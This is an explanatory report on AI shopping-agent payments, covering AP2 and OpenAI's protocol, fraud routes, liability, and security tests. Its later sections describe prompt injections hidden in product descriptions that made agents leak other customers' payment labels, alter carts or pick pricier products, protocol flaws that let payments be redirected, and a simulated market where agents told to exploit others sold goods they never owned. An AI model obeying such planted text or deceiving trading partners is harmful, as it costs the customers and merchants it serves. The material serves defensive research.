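In 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, and released version 0.2. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reduces the three mandates to two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it specifies a particular purchase.

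If the customer is present, the merchant signs the checkout and the agent passes it to a screen that no language model controls. The customer sees the shoes and the price there, then approves both closed mandates, for example with a fingerprint. The customer's digital wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

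If the customer wants the agent to buy without supervision, they sign open mandates in advance. The agent later finds the shoes and signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the merchant, wallet and processor compare the purchase with the customer's limits. The wallet should refuse to pay $125 for the shoes. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of such agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that buying without approval for each transaction creates risks that supervised buying does not. They also described AP2 in early 2026 as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation.

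The limits are less flexible than the customer's request. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the standard limit on products is a list of acceptable product codes. The agent must therefore turn "running shoes" into a list of codes before the customer signs. Companies can define other kinds of limits, but each needs a rule that ordinary software can check, which is hard to write for a requirement like "comfortable".

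The documentation also shows how easily a program could get the units of a price limit wrong. It defines the permitted price range in cents, but its short example uses 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that read 12,000 cents as $12,000 would let the agent spend up to 100 times the intended limit.

Open mandates are also riskier the longer they last, because a criminal has more time to misuse them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate for a $199 pair of shoes lasts one hour. But a customer waiting for a sale may need a mandate that lasts for weeks.

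### What each signature proves

| Signature | What it proves | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant's, on the checkout | This merchant offered these items at this price | That the shoes exist, are genuine or will arrive |
| The customer's, on a closed mandate | Somebody with access to the customer's key approved this purchase | That it was the customer, or that nobody had deceived them |
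| The customer's, on an open mandate | Somebody with that access approved these limits | That the customer would have wanted this particular purchase |
| The agent's, on a closed mandate | Software with the agent's key made this choice | That nobody had manipulated the agent |

Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. The customer's signature also covers the merchant's, so neither side can later change the product or the price without leaving evidence. But a fake shop can still sign a false offer. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2026) notes that neither AP2 nor the protocol OpenAI uses specifies whether the product that arrives matches the one on display.

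AP2 allows the company behind the agent to sign in place of the customer's device, after asking the customer for approval on the company's own screen. The company must keep the signing key out of the agent's reach. Even so, the signature proves only that the company vouches for the customer's approval, which is weaker evidence than a signature from the customer's device if the customer and the company later disagree.

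### OpenAI and Stripe's simpler token

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, also in 2025. OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains how a purchase inside ChatGPT works. The shop sends OpenAI a list of its products, prices and stock, and can update it every 15 minutes. When the customer chooses the shoes, ChatGPT collects the delivery and payment details and opens a checkout on the shop's own system. The shop adds tax, runs its fraud checks, and accepts or declines the order.

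Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment processor, or to the shop itself if it meets strict security standards. OpenAI attaches an allowance that names the shop and the checkout, sets a maximum amount and an expiry time, and permits one use. The processor returns a token with those restrictions, and OpenAI forwards it to the shop. A thief who copied the token could not spend it at another shop or for more than the maximum amount.

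OpenAI must also send risk signals, such as a score for "card testing", in which criminals try out stolen card numbers. The shop no longer sees the customer's behavior itself, but it receives an assessment from a company that did. OpenAI signs the request so that the processor can check its origin and confirm that nobody has altered it. But the request has no field for the customer's signature. If the customer later denied the purchase, the shop would probably depend on OpenAI's records.

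Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (March 2026) reported that OpenAI and retailers had turned to other approaches after Instant Checkout produced weak results. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that the e-commerce company Shopify now let merchants sell through AI chats while keeping the checkout on their own sites. A shop regains some of the lost signals if the customer pays on its site.

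According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's website, any AI agent can call a participating shop's checkout, and the shop can refuse particular agents or transactions. The shop therefore needs a way to tell which agents to trust.

### What Visa and Mastercard add

Visa and Mastercard want to vouch for agents. Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An agent that Visa has approved signs its visits to a shop's website and labels each one as browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens in place of card numbers. In both programs, the shop can tell that it is dealing with a known agent, but not whether the agent has interpreted its customer's request correctly.

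Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how agents, shops and wallets exchange a customer's permission, while Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that a bank or card network can check without relying on the AI company's private logs. That would help a bank that sees a $180 charge but not the $120 limit, if the bank receives the evidence and uses it.

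By September 2026, both networks had released products for managing the risks of agents and were working with the payment company Ant International on a shared Know Your Agent protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). In November, Visa launched a new version of its wallet for agents, Visa CLI (*Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, PYMNTS, 2026). The networks earn fees when people pay by card, so they have an interest in making agents seem safe to use. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reported that many shoppers still hesitated to let agents spend their money.

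### Four routes for fraud

**A criminal's agent poses as a customer's.** A bot with a list of stolen cards can claim to be a shopping assistant. Signed visits make it hard for the bot to impersonate a well-known agent, because it lacks that agent's key. But the criminal can open an account with a genuine agent service under a false name, and the agent's signature will then be valid even though the customer's identity is fake. AP2's designers expected companies to start with hand-picked lists of approved agents. These lists keep out unknown bots but don't stop a dishonest customer from using an approved agent.

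**A shop or a web page deceives an honest agent.** A fake shop may offer the shoes for $89 and never send them, or a page may contain a prompt injection. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security study of AP2, notes that a prompt injection can bias an agent's choice of product or make it disclose another user's data. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the signed limits to contain the damage. They would stop an agent from spending $5,000, but not from paying a thief $120 for worthless shoes.

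The $120 limit caps an agent's total spending only if someone counts the purchases. AP2 forbids an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases at once, but it lets wallets and card networks decide whether to reject the extra ones. If they accepted those purchases, and the software guarding the agent's key also failed, a hijacked agent could use the same limit ten times and spend $1,200.

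**A criminal takes over an agent or gives it stolen credentials.** Someone who breaks into the customer's account gets the saved card, the usual address and an agent with a good record. The criminal could instead add a stolen card to their own account with an agent service. AP2 can require approval on the customer's device, which stops a thief who has only the password but not one who also has the phone and its passcode.

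**The customer falsely denies the purchase.** This is first-party fraud, and the customer can now blame the agent. AP2's first version gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the customer signed a mandate for the final cart, it shows that they accepted the blue ones. If they signed only an intent mandate, an arbitrator has to compare the order with the instructions, and vague instructions leave room for dispute.

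The four checks that Peters recommended to retailers in Gerut's Fortune article match these routes only partly.

| Peters's question | Main fraud it addresses | What can help answer it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the consumer consent? | Takeover and false denial | A signed mandate | A thief signs on a stolen phone |
| Is the agent faithful to the consumer's intent? | Deception of an honest agent | Comparing the cart with the signed limits | A bad purchase within the limits |
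| May the agent buy as well as browse? | Takeover of an agent that had permission only to look | Visa's labels, a payment mandate or OpenAI's token | The agent has permission but pays a fake shop |
| Is there a real consumer behind it? | A criminal's agent | Identity checks such as Experian's Agent Trust | A criminal passes with a stolen identity |

All four questions are about the buyer, which makes sense as advice to retailers. Customers who shop through an agent also need to know whether the shop is real, and retailers need to know whether a real, consenting customer plans to lie about the purchase later. Amazon avoids the four questions by generally blocking other companies' shopping agents.

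### Who bears the loss under US rules

The protocols provide evidence for disputes but do not settle them. AP2's first version introduces a table of how liability "could be allocated", but the table lists only evidence, not who pays. Each card network sets its own terms. OpenAI states that the merchant and its processor remain responsible for refunds and for chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment at the merchant's expense.

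Federal law already limits customers' losses from ordinary theft. The Truth in Lending Act caps liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50. Regulation E caps it at $50 or $500 for debit cards and electronic transfers, depending on how quickly the customer reports a lost or stolen card. Customers can lose more if they wait over 60 days to report a theft that appears on their statement. Under both laws, the bank must prove that the customer authorized a disputed payment, so the customer is usually protected if a criminal hijacks the agent's account or uses a stolen card. The bank can often recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, unless it confirmed the buyer's identity at checkout.

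The law is much less clear when the customer's own agent pays $180 instead of $120. Regulation E does not treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it. The official commentary says the customer is fully liable even if that person exceeds the permission the customer gave, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Its examples are a family member and a co-worker.

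A bank's lawyer could argue that the AI company is in the same position as the co-worker. The customer's lawyer could reply that the customer had handed over only a token with a $120 limit, and that software is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organization. The bank could answer that if the agent is only a tool, the customer made the payment.

Prompt injection also raises a dispute over whether a payment was unauthorized. The commentary treats a payment as unauthorized if a thief obtained the card or login through fraud. But a criminal who plants text on a web page may never obtain either, because the agent keeps the credentials and sends the money itself.

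With a credit card, the result may depend on "apparent authority", meaning what the customer's conduct reasonably led others to believe the agent could do. A signed limit would make it harder for anyone who saw it to claim that $180 looked acceptable. In AP2's second version, the price limit is in the payment mandate, which the wallet, card network and processor check. The merchant checks only the limits on products and shops, so it could truthfully say that it never saw the $120 limit.

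The customer cannot cancel an order just because no human reviewed it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract without anyone looking at its terms. If the shoes never arrive, a credit card customer can dispute the charge as a billing error. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, so they depend on the card network's chargeback rules. Someone whose agent paid a fake shop by bank transfer may have no right to a refund.

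Retailers still face the question of who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers Prepare for Agent-Driven Shopping at Scale*, and bankers were discussing it at an industry conference in November 2026. Experian's claim that liability is unclear is therefore fair for agents that make mistakes or are tricked. The claim is much weaker for stolen cards and hijacked accounts, where the existing rules mostly still work.

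### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law generally requires two separate proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and ties the approval to a specific amount and payee. AP2's glossary lists this link, called "dynamic linking", as a core requirement. A customer who approves the final cart sees the amount and payee, but signing a $120 limit and a list of shops may not be enough on its own, because the customer doesn't know exactly how much will be paid or to which shop.

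The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and customers there are usually liable for no more than £35 of an unauthorized payment. Since October 2024, UK payment companies have also had to reimburse most people tricked by criminals into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. US law gives less protection for such transfers. But the UK reimbursement rule applies when the customer is deceived, and a bank could argue that the fake shop deceived only the agent.

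## Security tests of shopping and payment agents

AP2's signatures cannot rule out that somebody manipulated the agent. To measure how easily that happens, researchers plant text where an agent will read it, such as in a product description, and count how often the agent then acts against its user. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such an attack "agent hijacking". The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

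An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% after 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 15 attempts would reach about 95% (1 − 0.822¹⁵), so some targets must be much harder to attack than others. The 200-attempt rates are more relevant when a criminal can keep trying, and the single-attempt rate when each agent meets a trap only once.

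### Three attacks on Google's payment protocol

The earlier tests in *Whispers of Wealth* covered ten trials of one shopping task. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger test on the unmodified sample code that Google publishes for AP2. The researchers played a dishonest merchant who controlled the product descriptions but not the customer's request, the wallet or the model. All the customers and cards were fictional.

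| What the planted text made the agent do | Model | Successes | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 | 90% (79–96%) |
| Build a cart that differed from the displayed offer | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 | 56% (42–69%) |
| Choose the more expensive of two suitable products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 | 73.3% (63–81%) |

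The lookup and cart attacks hid an instruction in the description. The product-choice attack used only a false statement about the products, from which the agent drew the wrong conclusion. The signatures were valid even on the altered carts.

Only the lookup and cart attack rates come from the models that AP2's sample agents use by default, although the paper's abstract attributes all three rates to those models. The 73.3% rate comes from the default model's successor, which chose the more expensive product far more often than the default model did (23.3% of trials).

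The rates also depend on how persistently the attacking merchant revises the planted text. Louck and colleagues rewrote it over three rounds, and the success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the lookup and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the cart.

The lookup revealed only labels for another customer's payment methods, such as a card's brand and last digits, which are not enough to pay with. It worked because the sample wallet answered requests about any customer. According to the paper, a wallet could prevent the leak by checking whether the account belongs to the person who is logged in.

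The test used the sample agent designed for customers who approve the final cart, but no real customers took part. Someone buying running shoes might well notice an unfamiliar item or a changed price on the approval screen, but would be less likely to notice that the agent had passed over a cheaper pair.

Sample code is only a starting point for developers, and a finished product may have better protection, so Louck and colleagues also tried the product-choice attack on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false statement into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the same statement on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in 12 of 12 trials, compared with none of 12 for a page without the statement. The weakness therefore exists outside the sample code, though the assistant only recommended a product and did not buy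 it.

Google accepted the report on the lookup attack as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it. Google was still reviewing the product-choice findings when the authors wrote the paper.

### Checking the purchase instead of the text

A filter that searches product descriptions for suspicious wording is easy to evade. When Louck and colleagues had language models rewrite the planted instructions to get past their own filter, 79% of the cart attacks got through. Their main defense, A-VIP, checks the purchase instead:

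- **The account.** The wallet issues a single-use token for the customer who is logged in. The agent can no longer name an account, so planted text cannot make it name the wrong one.
- **The cart.** Software compares the cart with a stored copy of the offer and rejects items that were not on display, changed prices, wrong totals and payments to a different merchant. It stopped all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests.
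- **The choice.** If the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one, the customer has to confirm it.

The account and cart checks should rarely block a legitimate purchase, because a legitimate cart matches its offer. The confirmation rule is more likely to flag one. It flagged all 68 carts in which the attack had changed the product, but also all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the customer had stated no budget. It flagged none of the 8 legitimate requests with a budget.

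Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. That is doubtful because, under the rule, a budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount. If the customer allows $120, a manipulated agent could switch from an $80 pair of shoes to a $115 pair without asking. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, since a generous budget still leads to a confirmation request in another passage.

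AP2's own limits would have helped if the sample agent had used them. When applied to the results of a related test on 27 models, a list of approved payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling stopped all 534 inflated prices. Neither stopped any of the 597 unwanted extras that left the total unchanged.

### Faults that a better model cannot fix

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) distinguishes structural attacks, which work whichever model the agent uses, from semantic attacks, whose success depends on how the model interprets a text. A more capable model would not prevent a structural attack, because the fault is in the protocol.

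The study, published in July, lists 33 structural vulnerabilities in AP2 and two other platforms for AI agents, CoralOS and Fetch.ai's uAgents. Thirty-two fall into five classes, and the other combines three of them. Louck also built AIP-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing the attacks, and PCAT, a defense that inspects the traffic between agents and commerce services.

| Structural fault | Number found | Result with PCAT |
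|---|---|---|
| The platform accepts listings of agents or services without verifying them | 3 | Blocked |
| The platform takes the payee's address from an unverified source | 3 | Blocked |
| Login secrets appear in logs or other exposed places | 4 | Warning only |
| The platform checks and records a payment in separate steps, so two requests may spend the same money | 9 | Blocked |
| The platform doesn't properly check what a caller may do | 13 | Blocked |

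The combined attack hijacked a payment on CoralOS. The platform relied on a false description of a payment service, exposed the secret that protected the agent's session, and accepted the attacker's address as the payee's. Louck ran all three stages together with test accounts and no real money, but did not complete the final transfer, even on a test network. A real attacker would need unusual access, including to the platform's logs and the source of its service listings.

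Louck reports a 100% success rate for every attack the study measured on running software, but this covers only one of the 14 AP2 findings. The other 13 come from analyzing the sample code, which can show that a fault exists but not that a finished payment service still has it. Three of the AP2 faults occur only in the version written in Python, and three come from the protocol's design.

PCAT is also less complete than "four of five classes" suggests. It blocked the attacks from those four classes that Louck ran through it, and it stopped none of 10,000 harmless requests. But 14 of the 33 vulnerabilities, including six in AP2, lie outside the traffic it inspects and need separate repairs. Louck found the vulnerabilities, built the benchmark and designed the defense, and recommends an independent review before anyone relies on it.

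According to Louck, Google's reward program for open-source bugs declined this study's AP2 reports, citing their tier, but did not dispute the faults. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not yet responded, although a newer version of CoralOS had already fixed one of the faults.

### Do better models resist better?

Newer models are generally better at ignoring planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks involved using tools, writing code and operating computers. Later rounds have also included attacks meant to cause unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

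Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, made its largest agent-safety improvement over its predecessor in resisting prompt injection. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, The Decoder reported. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios that used Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials.

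Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time against OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Each company designs its own tests, so these figures do not show that Claude is safer than GPT. VentureBeat compared what AI companies had published by the spring of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.

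A model that resists one attack may still fail another. The table combines results from the two studies of payment platforms. A dash means they report no comparable test.

| Model | Obeyed an instruction to redirect a payment | Obeyed an instruction to look up another person's card | Believed a false claim and chose the more expensive product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 85% | 30% |
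| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | – | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | – | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | 5% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro never redirected the payment, but it usually believed the false claim, and did so slightly more often than the cheaper Flash model. Training a model to distrust instructions in web pages doesn't necessarily teach it to doubt factual claims on those pages. Opus 5 did better because it checked the claim with the merchant, suggested another product or declined to recommend the more expensive one.

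Testing mistakes can also make a model look safer than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first appeared to resist the false claim every time because a length limit cut off its answers before they named a product.

A model can resist deception and still deceive others. Kimi K3 fell for a similar false claim in only about 3% of 32 scenarios, but it had readily taken advance payments as the seller in Squire's furniture experiment.

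A dishonest shop may be able to cheat an agent without planted text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 45 shopping tasks, using a website that the researchers could alter during the purchase. In one version, the checkout total was 20% too high. GPT-5.1 was good at ignoring misleading pop-ups and banners but consistently missed the wrong total, even with written rules to check the sum and stop if it was wrong. Ordinary software can add up a cart more reliably, which is a good reason to leave that check to a program like A-VIP.

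Sales talk can also make an agent spend more. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), an agent was supposed to save money, but persuasive text across several pages of a shop led it to buy a $49.99 shirt even though it had seen one for $13.71.

### Markets in which agents trade with each other

In these tests, researchers attacked one agent at a time. "Computers scamming other computers" would require agents on both sides. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market in *BazaarBench*, using real eBay listings and 100 agents that could list second-hand goods, haggle and rate each other. They ran it for 30 simulated days, then let each of five models control 20 of the agents for another week.

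When these agents had ordinary instructions to trade honestly, 15.4% of the deals they agreed to as sellers ended in a completed sale of an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. Most of these problems were not fraud in the usual sense. The agents often lost track of their stock and promised the same item to two buyers.

When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. It rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for the newer GPT-5.5. A criminal's choice of model could therefore matter a lot. The share also changed little for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, so newer or larger models are not always more honest.

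Unlike most security tests, the simulation also estimated how much agents earned by being dishonest. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 under honest instructions to $33 under dishonest ones, mostly because agents sold goods they had never owned. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that buyers who inspected an item before confirming the sale would always discover a problem and refuse it. Earnings became almost equal, at $17.65 under honest instructions and $18.18 under dishonest ones. This protection would be weaker in an ordinary online shop, because buyers cannot inspect mailed goods until after delivery.

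### From a success rate to a loss

Laboratory tests show that an attack can work and how often it succeeds under test conditions. Estimating losses also requires knowing how many agents encounter the attack, how much each success earns, and how often a bank or marketplace reverses the payment. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time on a million agents succeeds 10,000 times, while one that works 73% of the time on 10,000 agents succeeds 7,300 times. None of the attack studies measured how many shopping agents criminals reach.

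The amount an attacker makes from each success also varies widely. In the product-choice attack, the merchant sells a real product at its displayed price, so it gains only the extra profit and might get a similar result from ordinary misleading advertising. An attacker who redirects a whole payment makes more, but needs more access and leaves a payee account that investigators can trace.

A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee safety either. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attacks, but he still advised against using such systems where an attack could cause irreversible damage. By the earlier rule of thumb, 6,000 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 1 in 2,000 for similar attacks, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

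Mao and colleagues identified 12 ways in which a failure in one part of an agent payment system could cause harm in another, three of which they described as more speculative because few studies directly support them. Tests of finished products would provide better evidence than tests of sample code. Gray Swan's latest public competition offers prizes for attacks on agent software already in use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

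### Recognizing a fraudulent agent by its behavior

If an attack gets past the agent, the payment company may still notice that the purchase is unusual. Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, tested this idea with artificial card transactions in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026). Ogunsusi added invented AI agents with spending limits and permissions, then simulated 12,317 attacks. The detector combined each customer's past spending with checks on the agent's identity and permissions.

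The detector caught all the attacks in which an agent exceeded its permissions or misused delegated spending authority, and over 99% of those involving impersonation or abnormal behavior. However, the simulation defined some attacks by the same rules that the detector checked, which makes these results less impressive. For example, software can easily catch an agent buying outside its permitted scope if it has a record of that scope.

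Compromised agents were much harder to catch. Their detection rate was 72%, and the system automatically approved 27% of their transactions. These results are the most relevant to prompt injection, because a manipulated agent keeps its genuine identity and may stay within its limits. In the shoe example, neither the $115 price nor the shop would necessarily look unusual.

The system referred or rejected about 1% of legitimate transactions and approved 35% of fraudulent ones, which accounted for 17% of the money in fraudulent transactions. Ogunsusi had to simulate the agents because few public datasets record real payments by AI agents. A bank would still have to find out how these rates change with real agents and with criminals who adapt to the detector.

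## Fraud, lawsuits and rules involving AI agents in 2026

According to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Over the same period a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. Agents accounted for roughly one dollar in 2,000, or a little less if Stripe's total has grown since. Stripe had no reason to understate the figure, because its digital wallet connects AI assistants to bank accounts.

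### How much agents were buying

Surveys suggest much wider use. In April 2026, 31% of more than 2,000 American consumers surveyed by Experian said they had used AI tools to support online purchases or bookings. "Support" could include asking a chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy and then ordering it yourself, so the result doesn't show that any AI paid for anything. In its August press release, Experian (2026) reworded this to say that consumers had used AI "to shop and transact online", which sounds much closer to autonomous buying.

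The same consumers were wary of giving AI more responsibility. Only 21% were comfortable relying on it to complete travel purchases, and 17% to make decisions about financial services. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) similarly reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

Experian's survey also came too early to include the agents that did most of the buying in November. In September, Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent that can shop and pay, and OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots. Dots can make purchases through accounts the user connects, but Fortune reported that OpenAI didn't open Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month until 2 December, two days after Cyber Monday.

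Sales statistics can also exaggerate the role of agents, because many count purchases that people made themselves. State of AI cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI and agents influenced about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025, worth $262 billion. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites was 91% higher than a year before. Adobe counts people who click a link to a shop in a chatbot or AI browser and then decide for themselves whether to buy.

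Adobe also reports that this traffic grew 1,373% over two years, to 14.73 times its starting level. Growth slowed from almost eightfold in the first year (14.73 ÷ 1.91) to 1.91-fold in the second.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that an agent completed at shops that use Forter's fraud prevention. Agents completed 197 times as many orders in the five days to Cyber Monday as in the 2025 peak season, mainly because they bought almost nothing in 2025. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase, partly because agents book travel. Over the preceding 90 days, 72% of agent orders cost less than $200.

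*美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on the Chinese business website 虎嗅网, reports that agents account for 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. These shares conflict with the article's average order sizes, which show agents spending more than twice as much per order. At that size, 0.4% of orders would make up about 0.9% of the value, so the two shares must come from different data, or one of them is wrong. All of these percentages are below the 1.5% of online retail sales, or $20.9 billion, that eMarketer forecast for AI platforms in 2026, though that forecast may include sales in which a person paid.

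### Most agents bypass the new payment protocols

Muse and Grok, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, use a shop's ordinary web pages as a person would, filling the cart, typing in the address and paying. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday went through ordinary pages and 20% through a commerce protocol such as OpenAI's. In early September, before Muse appeared, only 15% had gone through ordinary pages.

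Protocol orders probably grew several-fold as well, even though their share of agent orders fell from 85% to a fifth, because total agent orders rose 16-fold between the start of September and the end of November. But Muse grew much faster and placed 53% of agent orders in the last week of November. The mandates and restricted tokens that companies designed to make agent purchases safer may therefore protect only a minority of those purchases.

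ChatGPT placed 18% of that week's orders, all through OpenAI's protocol. This is surprising because *Agentic Commerce* (2026), a paper by the investor Activant Capital, reports that OpenAI shut down Instant Checkout within six months. Some shops evidently still accepted orders through the protocol after OpenAI dropped the original product.

### What fraud companies have recorded

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that LexisNexis, which sells fraud prevention, recorded 59% more bot attacks in 2025. LexisNexis counted traffic from AI agents separately and found only about 1,000 events in January 2025, although that traffic grew by 450% in the fourth quarter. Ordinary bots almost certainly caused the rise in attacks.

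In January 2026, Forter reported that automated fraud attempts had risen 202% in a year among the 400,000 businesses that use its services, according to eCommerceNews US's *Forter unveils AI copilot to tackle surging fraud risk* (2026). The figure covers attempts rather than losses and does not separate AI agents from simpler bots. Forter published the figure while launching a new product.

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports data from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots. From July to September 2026, Arkose classified 77.4% of AI agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. It linked no sessions by Muse or a rival agent, Instinct, to an attack. But 96.8% of Instinct's sessions looked medium or high risk, because the agent uses techniques that criminals also use.

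The other 22.6% of agent sessions, which Arkose did not classify as legitimate, may include criminals' agents but are not confirmed fraud. Arkose also identified 70.5% of registration sessions as attempts to create fake accounts. Lagonsin does not make clear whether these sessions came from AI agents or from automated programs in general, so the figure cannot show how often AI agents open fake accounts.

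Arkose's result for Muse and Instinct is good news for shops that want to admit consumer agents. It is weaker evidence about the safety of people who use those agents, because Arkose protects banks, travel companies and other legitimate businesses and would not see Muse pay a fake shop. Arkose also has an interest in showing that legitimate agents look suspicious, since it sells software that distinguishes them from fraudulent ones.

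Some other sources give warnings rather than cases. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* expected trials of agentic commerce to raise risks in 2026 by bringing new kinds of fraud and unclear liability. Experian's April business survey charts seven kinds of AI-enabled fraud risk, from phishing to deepfake video, but not fraud through shopping agents, although Experian had listed machine-to-machine fraud first in its forecast three months earlier. The closest category, automated bot attacks, worried 40% of businesses.

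None of these figures measures confirmed losses through shopping agents, but the small volume of agent sales limits how large some of those losses could be. If thieves had taken all $20 million in agent sales that Stripe recorded, the loss would have been about 0.13% of the fraud losses Americans reported to the FTC in 2025. Stripe is only one processor, and the limit does not cover criminals whose agents pose as human shoppers, because their purchases would not be counted as agent orders.

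### Why agent fraud could go uncounted

Muse looks like an ordinary Chrome browser to websites, according to Lagonsin. If a customer disputes a purchase that Muse made, the shop and the bank may record it as a normal online order. Signifyd, which also sells fraud prevention, warns that fraudulent agent orders can look "too clean", without the failed payments and repeated attempts that usually expose criminals. The four routes to fraud described earlier leave different traces.

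| Route | Who is likely to notice | How the fraud could escape the count |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal's agent poses as a customer's | The shop, or the owner of the stolen card | The agent passes for a person, so the bank records ordinary card fraud |
| A shop or web page deceives an honest agent | The customer, if the goods never arrive | The customer blames the shop, or never learns that a cheaper product was available |
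| A criminal takes over an agent | The owner of the account | The bank records an ordinary account takeover |
| The customer falsely denies the purchase | The shop | It looks like an honest complaint about an agent's mistake |

Disputes also take time to appear, because card networks often give customers up to 120 days to contest a charge. Most agent orders on Forter's network date from after Muse's launch in September, and many disputes over the Black Friday orders will not appear until 2027.

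The most useful figure would be the share of agent orders that customers dispute, compared with other orders of the same kind and price. Comparing all agent orders with all other orders could mislead, because expensive purchases and travel bookings may attract more disputes whether an agent or a person places the order. Neither Stripe's sales total nor Forter's order counts provide this figure.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

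The best-known legal dispute over shopping agents began before Experian made its forecast. In late 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, to block the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can buy products on Amazon for its user. Amazon says it blocks other companies' agents for security and privacy, according to Gerut. It also has commercial reasons, since retailers want direct contact with customers to recommend products and collect data.

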